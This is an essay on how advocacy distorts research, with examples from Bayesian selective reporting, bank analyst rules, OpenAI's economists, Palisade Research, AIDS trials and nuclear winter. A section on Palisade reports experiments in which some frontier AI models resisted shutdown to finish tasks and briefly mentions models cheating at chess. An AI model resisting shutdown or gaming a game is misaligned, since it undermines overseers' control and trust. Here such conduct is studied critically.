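A community can reach a false conclusion even if nobody in it reasons badly. Suppose researchers run ten studies to test whether a certain way of training AI models makes the models deceive their testers. Each study has a 60 per cent chance of a positive result if the claim is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. Five of the studies come out positive.

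Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, each positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each negative result multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. Five of each cancel out, so someone who started at even odds and read all ten studies would still be at even odds.

Now suppose an advocacy arm sends round a digest that summarises the five positive studies accurately and doesn't mention the others. A reader who thinks these are the only studies multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times and arrives at about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent.

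Researchers also read digests meant for politicians, especially when the subject is close to their own and they don't have time to read ten papers, and they carry the error into their work. If one of them runs an eleventh study and gets a negative result, the confidence of someone who had read everything should fall to 40 per cent, but the digest reader's falls only to 84 per cent, and that reader may well dismiss the result as a fluke. Another researcher might read both the digest and a colleague's review article without knowing that the colleague relied on the digest. This reader counts the same five studies twice and reaches 98 per cent.

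| What the reader has seen | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The five positive studies | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| The five positive studies and a new negative one | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| The five positive studies, counted twice | 58 to 1 | 98% |

More research makes this worse. If the claim is false and researchers run a hundred studies, about forty will be positive by chance. Someone who reads all hundred will put the odds against the claim at more than 3,000 to 1, while someone who reads only the forty positive ones will be almost certain that it is true.

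A complete register of planned studies and their results removes the error, provided people consult it. Anyone who received the digest could look up the question, find ten entries and return to even odds. Even a reader who knew only that ten studies existed, and that the arm passed on every positive result, could work out that the other five were negative. This is a stronger reason for the publication rules that supporters of separation propose than any worry about researchers' motives, because honest, unbiased people would still need those rules.

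Real readers usually discount what campaigners send them, and the 88 per cent figure applies to a reader who doesn't. But an advocacy arm gains trust from its connection with researchers, and members of a close-knit field probably trust their own side's digest more than outsiders would.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner studied the same process on a larger scale in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), with the tobacco industry in mind. In their computer model, a network of scientists compares a familiar option with a new one that is in fact slightly better. The scientists run experiments, share the results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Because the difference is small, some honest experiments make the new option look worse. The model also includes policymakers, who read results but run no experiments, and a propagandist, who wants the policymakers to reject the new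 option. In one version, the propagandist runs experiments and publishes only those with the desired result. In another, the propagandist runs no experiments and passes on only the scientists' own misleading results.

Both strategies can work. The policymakers may settle on the false belief even when the scientists, who see one another's full results, agree on the true one. Small studies help the propagandist because they come out wrong by chance more often than large ones. AI safety researchers publish many small experiments, so a selective campaigner has plenty to choose from.

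The scientists in this model aren't misled because they don't read the propagandist's selection of evidence. An AI safety researcher who relies on the advocacy arm's digest is in the same position as the model's policymakers, at least on that question. Like any simulation, the model shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

### When money chooses the method

A field can become one-sided even if researchers report all their results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) discusses drugs that doctors once gave to heart attack patients to suppress irregular heartbeats. Researchers who judged the drugs by whether heartbeats became regular got good results. A large trial that counted deaths then found that patients on some of these drugs were more likely to die.

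In Holman and Bruner's model, scientists sincerely prefer different methods, some of which happen to favour a company's product. The company funds the scientists whose methods already favour its product, without bribing anyone or asking for a particular result. The money lets them run more studies, and newcomers tend to learn from productive scientists, so the favourable method spreads through the field without any scientist becoming less honest.

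A donor who wants stricter AI regulation could do the same without intending to, by supporting teams whose tests readily make models misbehave. An AI company could do the opposite by supporting teams whose tests rarely do. This is another reason to want several donors who disagree, since they would fund more than one method.

A register does not protect against this. Suppose the funded teams use a test that comes out positive 60 per cent of the time whether or not the claim is true, so it carries no information. They register ten studies, report all ten, and six are positive. A reader who assumes the test is as good as the one in the earlier example will multiply the odds by 1.5 six times and by two-thirds four times, and end up 69 per cent confident in the claim. An outside team that repeated the studies exactly would get the same kind of results and seem to confirm them. It would have to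 use a different test to find the mistake.

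## Whether separation holds in practice: stock analysts, OpenAI's economists and Palisade Research

American banks have tried separation for longer than any AI organisation, and economists have measured the results. A large bank employs both stock analysts, who study companies and advise investors to buy, hold or sell their shares, and investment bankers, who earn fees by helping companies sell new shares or take over other firms. Companies prefer to hire a bank whose analysts praise them, so the bankers want the analysts to praise clients even when the clients don't deserve it. In 2003 regulators reached a settlement with ten of the biggest firms that required them to keep their analysts separate from their bankers. Two more firms accepted much the same terms a year later.

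### How bankers influenced the analysts

GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, lists what investigators said they found. Bankers helped to evaluate the analysts and influenced which companies they covered. Firms set analysts' pay partly by how much they had helped the banking side. Analysts joined sales presentations at which bankers implicitly promised favourable research. Most of the ways a campaign could influence research therefore had a close equivalent at the banks, with far more money at stake. At one point, analysts at investment banks and brokers were making 35 recommendations to buy for every one to sell.

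Some analysts apparently didn't believe what they published. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, accused Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch of publishing opinions that contradicted the negative views he expressed in private. The defendants neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the SEC's announcement, *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*. In *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior*, De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007) studied 50 cases from the settlement in which analysts' public statements differed from their private beliefs. While the misleading statements stood, most small trades, which usually come from individuals, were purchases, and most large trades, which usually come from institutions, were sales.

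These analysts were closer to liars than to people deceived by motivated reasoning, which makes their behavior easier to correct with a rule. An analyst who privately thinks a share is worthless will probably stop praising it once the praise no longer earns a bonus, but new pay rules won't change the mind of a safety researcher who has sincerely come to believe a campaign's claims. However, the 50 cases are those that investigators could document, so we can't tell from them how many other analysts honestly believed their own optimism.

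### What the wall changed

Under the settlement, a firm could not base an analyst's pay on banking revenue or on bankers' opinions of the analyst. Bankers lost their say in which companies analysts covered and, according to Cydney Posner of the law firm Cooley, in the research budget. Analysts had to stay out of sales pitches. The research and banking departments had to work in separate places, and almost every conversation between them needed a chaperone.

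Some of the settlement's requirements didn't depend on a wall between research and banking. Each firm had to publish its analysts' past ratings and price forecasts, so that investors could see who had been right. For five years, each firm also had to give its customers research from at least three independent companies chosen by an outside consultant. The firms paid $432.5 million for the independent research, out of a total of about $1.4 billion.

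Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that the new rules did much of what regulators wanted. Before the rules, analysts whose firm had recently helped a company sell shares were more likely than other analysts to recommend those shares. Afterwards, they were no more likely to do so. However, they were still reluctant to publish negative ratings of their firm's clients, so some of the bias remained.

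Kadan and colleagues also looked at how much investors could learn from the ratings. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and negative ratings became more common and less informative. Ratings as a whole became less informative. One possible reason is that many firms had replaced a five-step scale with a three-step one, which left analysts less room to distinguish a good company from an excellent one. Another is that a "hold" strongly hints at a negative view when it comes from an analyst who almost never says "sell", but may be only a neutral rating when it comes from an honest analyst.

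GAO found a similar pattern when it reviewed ten studies of the reforms. Five of the six that looked at the mix of ratings found that analysts had become less positive. The evidence that research had become more useful was much weaker. Only one of four studies of informativeness found an improvement, and two studies of earnings forecasts had conflicting results. An institutional investor told GAO that research was now more independent but not necessarily better. Separation can remove a bias without making research more useful, and people who want it for AI safety should not expect it to do more.

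The rules probably caused less of the fall in optimism than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. The ratio of buy to sell recommendations had dropped from its peak to 3 to 1 by June 2003, but the decline began in mid-2000, almost two years before the first of the new rules. Share prices were falling for much of that time, which gave analysts other reasons to become less optimistic. Wu, Wilson and Wu, in *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*, dealt with this by comparing American analysts with analysts abroad. Optimism fell more in the United States, though some of the results were mixed.

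### Why the same kind of rule failed at other banks

A more revealing comparison is between American banks. From 2002, regulators had also introduced rules for the whole industry. These stopped bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports, and firms from paying analysts for specific deals, but they were weaker than the settlement in several respects. Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, describes a study with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller of ratings from 1998 to 2009. The three compared each analyst's rating of a company with the median rating from all analysts. This largely removes the influence of a falling market, which affects everyone who rates the same company.

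At the twelve banks in the settlement, analysts' extra optimism about their own bank's clients fell by as much as 81 per cent. At the other banks it remained strong, even though the industry-wide rules applied there too. Larocque and the other two researchers concluded that those rules had been largely ineffective at large banks outside the settlement, and that investigation and punishment had discouraged bias at the twelve. That is plausible, but the twelve also had stricter rules and independent monitors, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It does show that a bank could formally separate its analysts from its investment bankers and keep most of the bias.

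The study also found that, at the twelve banks, the bias persisted only among analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Their replacements showed none, and by the end of the period the bias had disappeared. At the other banks, new analysts were biased too. The researchers thought the twelve banks must have changed their culture, hiring or training. A research group that separates from a campaign after years of close work with it may likewise see little benefit until some of its staff have left.

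Even the stricter separation had gaps. GAO reports that one of the settlement firms failed for almost nine months to block electronic messages between its analysts and bankers, and that examiners learned of this from the firm itself. An investor group pointed out that analysts and bankers could talk outside the office. Firms could still pay analysts according to the profits of the whole company, which depended partly on banking, so an analyst who upset a big client would earn a little less. Staff at two organisations with the same donor are in a similar position, since a failed campaign could reduce the money available to both.

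The wall did not remove analysts' other incentives. Analysts publish ratings, but they also pass useful information to fund managers in private. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024) point out in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* that analysts therefore have to weigh how much a public rating reveals against what their private information is worth to clients. This could be part of why ratings became less informative.

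After the settlement, many analysts also began to express enthusiasm by labelling a few shares "top picks", which restored some of the detail that the three-step scale had removed. *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* found that these were better investments on average than ordinary buy recommendations, but also more likely to be shares in clients of the analyst's bank, so some of the conflict of interest returned too. Unlike ordinary investors, institutions could tell the good picks from the bad ones.

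### The end of the settlement

The settlement's restrictions no longer apply. A court removed some of them in 2010 but kept the rules on budgets, coverage and physical separation. According to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the agency agreed on 5 December 2025 to end the rest, subject to the court's approval. Robert Cook, who runs FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory body, notes in *Time to Move On* that the court has since approved.

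Analysts still work under FINRA's Rule 2241, which dates from 2015 and covers more than 250 firms besides the surviving members of the original twelve. Bankers can't review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and analysts can't help to win banking business. Firms must keep barriers between the two departments but can largely decide how. The main restriction lost is the near-total ban on unsupervised contact between bankers and analysts. The banks had complained that it stopped harmless conversations. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) gives their example of a banker who wanted to ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call.

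Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, argued that the change could make analysts corrupt again. Cook replied that the settlement hadn't prevented misconduct. In 2014, analysts at several firms, some in the settlement and some not, improperly tried to win business from a company that was preparing to sell shares, and FINRA punished both groups of firms under its own rules. This is a fair point about enforcement, though Cook was defending rules that his own organisation wrote. The study by Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller gives some reason for concern, since it found that the industry-wide rules before 2241 had done little at banks outside the settlement. But it ended in 2009, so it can't show whether the newer rule works better.

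Supporters of the change also worried about cost. *SEC Consents to Modifications to Global Research Settlement* (Free Writings & Perspectives, 2025) reports the argument of Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, that analysts had covered fewer companies since the settlement. Cook agreed that coverage was shrinking, especially for smaller companies, but gave several causes. The wall may have been one of them, because when bankers can't pay for research out of the deals it helps to win, someone else has to want it enough to pay for it. A small safety organisation that separated research from advocacy would meet the same problem much sooner.

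### Who decides what OpenAI's economists publish

OpenAI employs economists to study what AI does to jobs and the economy, while the rest of the company sells AI. No regulator requires it to keep the two separate. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises a December 2025 report in the magazine WIRED that one of these economists, Tom Cunningham, had left in September after becoming frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham wrote of a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". He feared that the research team itself was turning into an advocacy arm, whereas the LessWrong moderator had wanted a research community to acquire one.

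WIRED relied on four sources, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports the allegation that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. The company seemed more willing to publicise good news, such as a report that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day. At least one other member of the team had left.

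OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the team's analysis covered harms as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that he wasn't against discussing hard subjects, but that OpenAI also puts AI into the world and is therefore "expected to take agency for the outcomes".

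Kwon's message, read generously, is that a company that finds a problem should also work on a solution. But the same argument could justify withholding a finding until the company has a solution to announce with it, which might take years. Friedlander's answer doesn't rule this out, because a team can publish more every year and still withhold its most awkward results.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, had already complained when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics he considered important. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding his team and moving its economists under Chatterji. It also reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had once rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. None of this proves that anyone blocked a particular economics paper. The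 people who complained had also chosen to leave, and people who leave a company are more likely to have had a bad experience than those who stay.

In April 2026 OpenAI's economists released *The AI jobs transition framework*, a paper on the subject the company had been accused of avoiding. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* reports its main estimate that 18 per cent of American jobs are at relatively higher risk of disappearing in the near term. Even among those jobs, the economists thought reorganisation or growth more likely than outright losses. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) adds that people in the most vulnerable jobs already used AI for three times as many of the tasks it suits as people in safer jobs did. They still used it for much less than it could in principle handle.

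The report shows that OpenAI will publish about job losses, which weakens the simplest form of the allegation. It doesn't settle whether the company chooses which results to publish. The conclusions are mostly reassuring, and they may be right. The economists warn against understating the long-run effects as well as overstating the immediate ones. But they also call the transition "a force we can shape, not simply observe", which is close to what Kwon had told the staff. A reader can't tell whether the economists reached this view through their research or took it from the company.

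To find out, a reader would need to know which studies the team started but never published. Outsiders can't check an unpublished study the way investors could check an analyst's old ratings against later share prices, so the case rests on a leaked farewell message and anonymous sources. A public list of studies, with a reason for each one the company dropped, would have either supported or rebutted Cunningham's complaint. OpenAI could have published one while still protecting trade secrets and users' data.

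The banks' rules also suggest a remedy. The settlement took decisions about coverage away from bankers because they gained from the result. OpenAI could likewise take decisions about publication away from executives responsible for the company's reputation or sales. Such a rule would have limits, because the researchers share some of the company's outlook. *The "How" and "Why"*, which explains how OpenAI's economists choose their topics, begins with their beliefs, the first of which is that AI is transformational. That is a reasonable belief for an economist to hold, but OpenAI's business also depends on it.

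Cunningham now works at METR, where he studies how to measure the abilities of AI systems, according to its profile of him. He no longer faces OpenAI's conflict of interest, but his new colleagues may find it easier to believe bad news about AI than his old ones did.

### Palisade's experiments and its audiences

Palisade Research does not separate its research from its advocacy. It runs experiments on advanced AI models, briefs officials in Washington and makes videos for the public. In an appeal for donations for 2026, it reported that it had briefed dozens of policymakers over the past year, including members of Congress, and that it would work with them on draft policies. Petr Lebedev, who used to write and direct for the science video channel Veritasium, leads its public communication and works closely with the researchers.

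The appeal highlighted newspaper coverage and politicians who had cited the group's results. Palisade had about seven months of money left, and a fund had offered to match donations up to roughly $1.1 million. An organisation in this position has an obvious incentive to run experiments that make news.

Palisade also tests its explanations on people. In an online discussion of the group's work, a staff member described about 65 sessions that Palisade held in 2025 with small groups of paid participants. Some were local people, mostly college students, who came to the office, and others were recruited through survey sites and joined by video. The staff explained the dangers of AI as they understood them, noted what confused or surprised people, and revised the explanation for the next group. By the later sessions, the presentation was often fixed almost sentence by sentence. Participants could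 interrupt and object, but only about three sessions were organised around their questions. Palisade wanted to use what it learned to make videos answering common misunderstandings.

This is a good test of whether an explanation is clear, but not of whether it is true, because college students are no better placed to correct it than the public audiences that worried Shlegeris. To their credit, the staff member was frank. When someone in the discussion assumed that Palisade merely offered people information and let their curiosity lead, the staff member replied that this was not mainly what it did.

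Another participant made the more serious charge that one could roughly guess Palisade's results by asking what evidence would support the group's general views. The participant suggested that this might count as advocacy, or "motivated research".

A Palisade staff member replied by comparing the organization to scientists who believe that cigarettes cause cancer. Those scientists want to show it because they think it is true and important, and anyone could guess what their studies will find, but they can still do good research if they report negative results and don't overstate their claims. The staff member added that Palisade doesn't think current models pose the danger that worries it most, loss of human control, and that its staff had often failed to predict what models would do. For example, they expected some models to cheat at chess when cheating was the only way to win, but couldn't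 predict which ones. Palisade publishes the transcripts and code of these experiments so that others can check them.

The reply is right that a predictable result isn't necessarily a biased one, but it is less convincing about the kind of experiment Palisade runs. The staff member called the results "existence proofs", meaning demonstrations that a model can behave in a certain way. A researcher looking for such a proof can keep changing the conditions until the behaviour appears, and then publish everything about the version that worked. Even with open data and genuine transcripts, that would be selective reporting, because readers wouldn't know how many other versions had produced nothing. There is no evidence that Palisade did this, and it admits in its appeal that existence proofs reveal less than it would like about when and why models behave as they do. A public record of the versions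 it tried would be a better defence than the comparison with cigarettes.

### How critics corrected the shutdown result

Palisade's best-known finding is that some advanced AI models sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down before they have finished a task. Many people took this as a sign that AI systems might want to survive. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 paper from a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, proposed a simpler explanation. The team read the reasoning that Google's model wrote out during a similar test. The model seemed to be trying to finish its task and unsure whether that or the shutdown should come first. When the researchers made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. The same clarification worked on two OpenAI models.

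Palisade had meanwhile run follow-up tests with clearer instructions, which, according to Google DeepMind, reduced the resistance without eliminating it. The Google team then tried Palisade's wording in its version of the test and found that it worked less well than its own. Both groups had therefore found that models are very sensitive to how people phrase an instruction, and that some phrasings leave a good deal of resistance in place.

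In 2026 Palisade's Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish published the work in an academic journal as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They report more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. In their summary, they acknowledge that the results depended on the strength and clarity of the instruction not to resist, and on where in the prompt it appeared. They also maintain that some models resisted very often despite an explicit instruction not to. The title attributes the behaviour to unfinished tasks, which fits the Google team's explanation better than it fits a will to survive.

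The critics had an interest too, since Google's model was among those Palisade had reported on and a harmless explanation suited the company. But the Google team was careful not to rule out a mild preference for survival, and it accepted that misunderstood instructions could cause real accidents. Readers didn't have to trust either side's motives, because both had described their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

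People still disagreed about what the result meant. One reader of the Google post argued that the explanation missed the point. A system can't finish a task once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, and researchers had worried about this kind of reasoning for decades. On this view, clear instructions had outweighed the reasoning but hadn't removed it. A member of the Google team replied that the models had only reasoned about the job in front of them, which was little evidence that they would try to preserve themselves in general. The reader answered that a general problem would grow out of this kind of reasoning. By this stage the two agreed about what the models had done but differed about what to expect from more capable ones, a question that open data can do little to settle.

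### Walls, open data and outside critics

The banks outside the settlement show that separation achieves little without a strong threat of enforcement. The twelve banks in the settlement had both, because regulators had fined them and sent in monitors, and could go back to court. No one has comparable power over an AI safety organisation that breaks its own rules. Its donors come closest, since they could make grants depend on an outside check of who sets researchers' pay and who decides what to publish. That would help only if they were willing to withdraw money from a group whose campaign they liked.

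The correction at Palisade depended on both open data and outside critics. The Google researchers built their version of the test from transcripts that Palisade had released, before Palisade had shared its code. If Palisade had published only a summary, they would have had to guess at the conditions, and Palisade could have dismissed a different result as a different experiment. Releasing the transcripts would not have led to a correction, though, if no skilled team had wanted to study them.

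A small organisation can copy this more easily than it can copy the banks, because publishing transcripts costs far less than a second director and board. But critics are more likely to examine some results than others. The Google team had the staff and computing power to examine a result about its own company's product. Fewer people would have both the means and the motive to challenge a weak paper on how governments could verify a pause, particularly if most of its readers hoped it was right. A lottery that sends important claims to outside checkers, as Navaie proposes, would reach such papers.

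Neither remedy would have helped much at OpenAI. Critics can't examine a study that is never published, and the company had no rule keeping its executives out of publication decisions. Cunningham could only resign, which gave outsiders reason to suspect a problem but no way to learn what the research had found.

Corrections also need to reach the people who heard the original claim. Palisade's appeal quotes Representative Scott Perry, who cited the group in a congressional hearing and said that "the AI has chosen on occasion to further its goals" over those of the people who wrote the code. Palisade's paper describes something less sinister: models trying to complete a task people had given them. Palisade offered the quotation as proof of its influence and didn't point out the difference. An advocacy arm that keeps a list of everyone it has briefed could send them later findings, including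 those that make its original story less dramatic.

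## Activism and science together: AIDS, nuclear winter and climate

Habryka's worst fear was that campaigning would ruin the judgement of a whole community, and nobody can test that by watching debaters for two days. Research on AIDS, nuclear winter and climate change has involved campaigning for much longer. The AIDS campaigners were mostly patients and their friends, who taught themselves the science. Nuclear winter scientists campaigned on their own finding. Climate scientists write reports for governments under a rule against recommending policies, yet they still let a campaign group's mistake into one report.

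### How AIDS activists learned trial design

In the late 1980s AZT was the only approved drug against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, and it was not a cure. ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, became famous for its street protests. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) describes how some of its members also became experts on clinical trials. Epstein, a sociologist, sympathizes strongly with the activists but also presents their critics' views at length.

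AIDS activists wanted the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve drugs sooner, and they wanted patients to be able to get experimental drugs without joining a trial. Many researchers objected that nobody would then join one. In 1988 Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a San Francisco group, argued at a meeting of specialists that wider access would produce better evidence, because the restrictions were already ruining trials. He said that patients with no other way to get a drug cheated or even paid bribes to enter a study. Once in, they shared pills to reduce the risk of getting only a placebo, and many dropped out if they learned they were on one. In 1989 Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research programme, agreed to let some patients have promising drugs while trials were still going on.

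Few of the activists had scientific training. Mark Harrington, who had studied German critical theory and was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist, took home a foot-high stack of papers on one drug and read it about ten times before it made sense.

At a 1989 conference in Montreal, activists handed out ACT UP/New York's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989), which proposed new models for clinical trials. Susan Ellenberg, the chief biostatistician for the government's AIDS trials, picked up a copy. She disagreed with much of it but found many of its points sensible, and she later invited activists to join her working group of statisticians.

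Statisticians had been making some of the activists' complaints for years. Researchers liked to study patients who had one illness and took one drug, but people with AIDS usually had several illnesses and took several drugs. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people for a trial and found only three eligible. With the statisticians' support, the activists won looser entry rules, which made trials easier to fill and their results more relevant to ordinary patients. The trials also became more diverse. According to Epstein, the proportion of new participants who were white fell from 82 per cent in 1988 to 56 per cent in 1994.

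The activists changed their minds too. They had condemned placebos as immoral in trials for a fatal disease, a position that worked well in slogans. The statistician David Byar argued that a placebo was sometimes the quickest way to get an answer that would help patients. By 1991 Jim Eigo, one of ACT UP's leading experts, accepted placebos in short trials of important questions. Contact with research had made the campaign more careful, which is the reverse of the influence people in AI safety fear.

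### What the critics thought it cost

The most serious criticism was that activists had pushed regulators to accept weak evidence. Trials that measure survival take years, so activists wanted the FDA to rely on CD4 counts, which measure the immune cells that HIV destroys. The FDA approved two drugs, ddI and ddC, largely because they raised these counts. A large European trial called Concorde, reported in 1993, tested AZT in people with HIV who had no symptoms. Those who started the drug at once had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but they didn't live longer. After three years, 92 per cent of the first group and 93 per cent of the second were alive.

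American researchers had stopped a similar trial early, in 1989, when AZT seemed to be delaying illness. Martin Hirsch, one of those responsible, later said they would have been "strung up on trees" if they had withheld the result. They also had ordinary ethical reasons to stop, so the pressure may not have changed the decision. But because the Europeans continued their trial, they found that the early benefit faded.

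Donald Abrams, a researcher who advised the FDA, complained that the activists' insistence on CD4 counts had set AIDS research back ten years. Epstein considers this an exaggeration and suggests that without the activists, researchers might have run well-designed trials that patients refused to join or secretly sabotaged. Fauci also pointed out that trials still filled after patients gained other ways to get the drugs. Epstein's reply is reasonable, but nobody can check it, and it doesn't really excuse the reliance on CD4 counts. Deborah Cotton, a member of the FDA's advisory committee, had warned in 1992 that it would become hard to tell which drugs worked.

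Expertise also divided the activists. By the early 1990s some members of ACT UP/New York's Treatment & Data Committee had seats on the government committees that planned trials, won partly through a 1990 protest at which police arrested 82 people. Women in ACT UP had needed a sit-in to get a single meeting with the same officials. Some of them proposed a six-month halt to all such meetings, which bewildered Treatment & Data members who had campaigned for years to be let in. ACT UP was also trying to make decisions in meetings of nine hundred people. In 1992 the core of Treatment & Data left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), a smaller organisation with selective membership.

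Critics thought these experts, most of them white, educated men, had become too much like the scientists they dealt with. A leading colleague told one activist who wanted to discuss alternative treatments to leave the room. Garance Franke-Ruta, who joined ACT UP at 17 and later TAG, told Epstein that the activists demanded less as they learned more. Shlegeris's critics had a similar worry about moderates who spend their days with AI companies. In TAG's case, though, some of what its members stopped asking for was impossible, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether a campaigner has become more realistic or just more compliant.

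### Why the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA to wait

The FDA's advisers had considered ddC in April 1992, and Harrington was there to represent patients. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (Harrington, 2001), which looks back at these disputes, he admits that he saw no evidence the drug was safe and effective. But thousands of people were already taking it, and at a long meeting the night before, most activists had wanted it approved. He voted to approve it in combination with AZT because he thought his job was to represent them. His private belief seems to have been accurate, but he was not willing to act on it, and no experiment on self-persuasion would have detected that.

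The FDA approved ddC on condition that its maker, Roche, run further studies to show that it helped patients. According to Harrington, Roche never did. In 1993 a government trial found that 39 per cent of people taking AZT and ddC together became seriously ill or died, compared with 42 per cent on AZT alone and 43 per cent on ddC alone. These differences could easily have been due to chance. The lead researcher, Margaret Fischl, emphasised one group of patients who seemed to benefit from the combination. TAG members publicly accused her of searching the data for good news. Fischl and her colleagues replied that they had defined the groups before looking at the main results, but Ellenberg praised the activists for distrusting subgroup analyses.

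Roche's next drug was saquinavir, the first of a new class called protease inhibitors. Harrington had doubted the dose since 1992, when he sat on the committee that planned the government's trial of the drug. Roche hadn't tested it up to the highest dose patients could tolerate, and little of it seemed to reach the bloodstream. When he kept asking about this, two senior researchers went into the hallway with Roche's representative, looked at some papers, and came back to say that the dose was fine.

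In June 1994 Treatment Action Group (TAG) and three other organisations asked the FDA not to invite Roche to apply for early approval of its drug saquinavir yet. TAG's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) argued that Roche had tested the drug on too few people for too short a time. Nobody knew whether CD4 counts could predict the benefits of this type of drug, and the follow-up trials Roche had planned were too small to show how well it worked. Approval would also make it harder to study better drugs, because researchers would feel obliged to compare each new one with saquinavir instead of a placebo. Peter Staley of TAG, writing in the magazine POZ, called it the first time any AIDS activist had said "not so fast" about a drug's approval.

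TAG proposed a very large trial with few entry rules. Anyone with a CD4 count below 500 could join and keep taking most other drugs, and participants would be randomly assigned to one of two doses of saquinavir or a placebo. The sickest patients could get the drug outside the trial. Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* puts the size at 18,000 people, while Epstein mentions trials of up to 5,000.

Other activists were furious. According to POZ's *Protease Inhibited*, more than fifty organisations united to defend early approval, and Roche rejected the trial. Lein, who answered a hotline for people with HIV, said that TAG's members talked mainly to one another and had no patients to answer to. Many TAG members had HIV themselves and disputed this. TAG would still support early approval of a protease inhibitor under conditions that Harrington (1995) sets out in *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval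 for INVIRASE Brand Saquinavir*. The drug had to look safe, raise CD4 counts and lower the amount of virus in the blood. The company also had to have trials well under way that could show whether patients lived longer, and to offer the drug to people outside those trials.

The FDA approved saquinavir in late 1995, and two much stronger protease inhibitors followed within months. Harrington argues that thousands of people would otherwise have taken saquinavir a year earlier and developed resistance to it, which would have stopped the stronger drugs from working for them. His argument is plausible, but he is judging his own campaign, and he calls the timing "fortuitous". TAG was also wrong about the new tests for virus in the blood. It had mocked them in its newsletter as a toy for frustrated scientists, but they soon became a standard part of HIV care. Harrington regrets that TAG didn't consult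 other activists before sending the letter.

Over five years, activists helped to loosen the standard for approving drugs and then tried to tighten it. They had an unusually strong reason to correct themselves, because they and their friends were taking the drugs, and the results came in within a few years. A campaigner for a pause in AI development may never learn whether the pause was necessary.

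### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 the journal *Science* published a paper by Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues on how a nuclear war would affect the climate. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block most sunlight for weeks and that temperatures on land could fall to between -15°C and -25°C. Even a war that used a small fraction of the world's weapons might have this effect if it set enough cities on fire. They called the result "nuclear winter".

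Sagan, the best-known astronomer in America, had already described the findings on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. A large public conference in Washington followed the next day. About a hundred scientists had discussed the work at a private meeting that April, so some experts had examined it before Sagan publicised it. But for nearly two months, anyone else who doubted the claim had no published paper to check.

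Sagan also used the science to argue for a policy in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. He suggested that there might be a threshold, very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war could cause a climatic catastrophe, and said the superpowers should reduce their arsenals below it. The model was too simple to be very precise, because it treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over dry land, with no oceans, winds or seasons. The paper acknowledged that oceans would soften the cooling, but such caveats got much less attention than the prediction of a frozen summer.

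The climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider then used a three-dimensional model that included these features. In 1986 they reported in *Foreign Affairs* that a large war in summer would cool the northern mid-latitudes by roughly 12°C, about a third of the earlier figure. They judged the most apocalyptic conclusions extremely unlikely and found no good basis for a sharp threshold. They still thought the cooling could destroy harvests and that more people might die of hunger than in the explosions.

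By then, critics were treating nuclear winter as an example of politicised science. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist, wrote in *Nature* that the research had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, accused its supporters of presenting speculation as fact. Teller was not neutral about nuclear weapons, but Sagan had invited such attacks by tying a specific disarmament proposal to the first results from a crude model.

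Sagan damaged the credibility of nuclear winter again in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. He warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in Asia. The smoke stayed too low, and he later listed the prediction among his mistakes.

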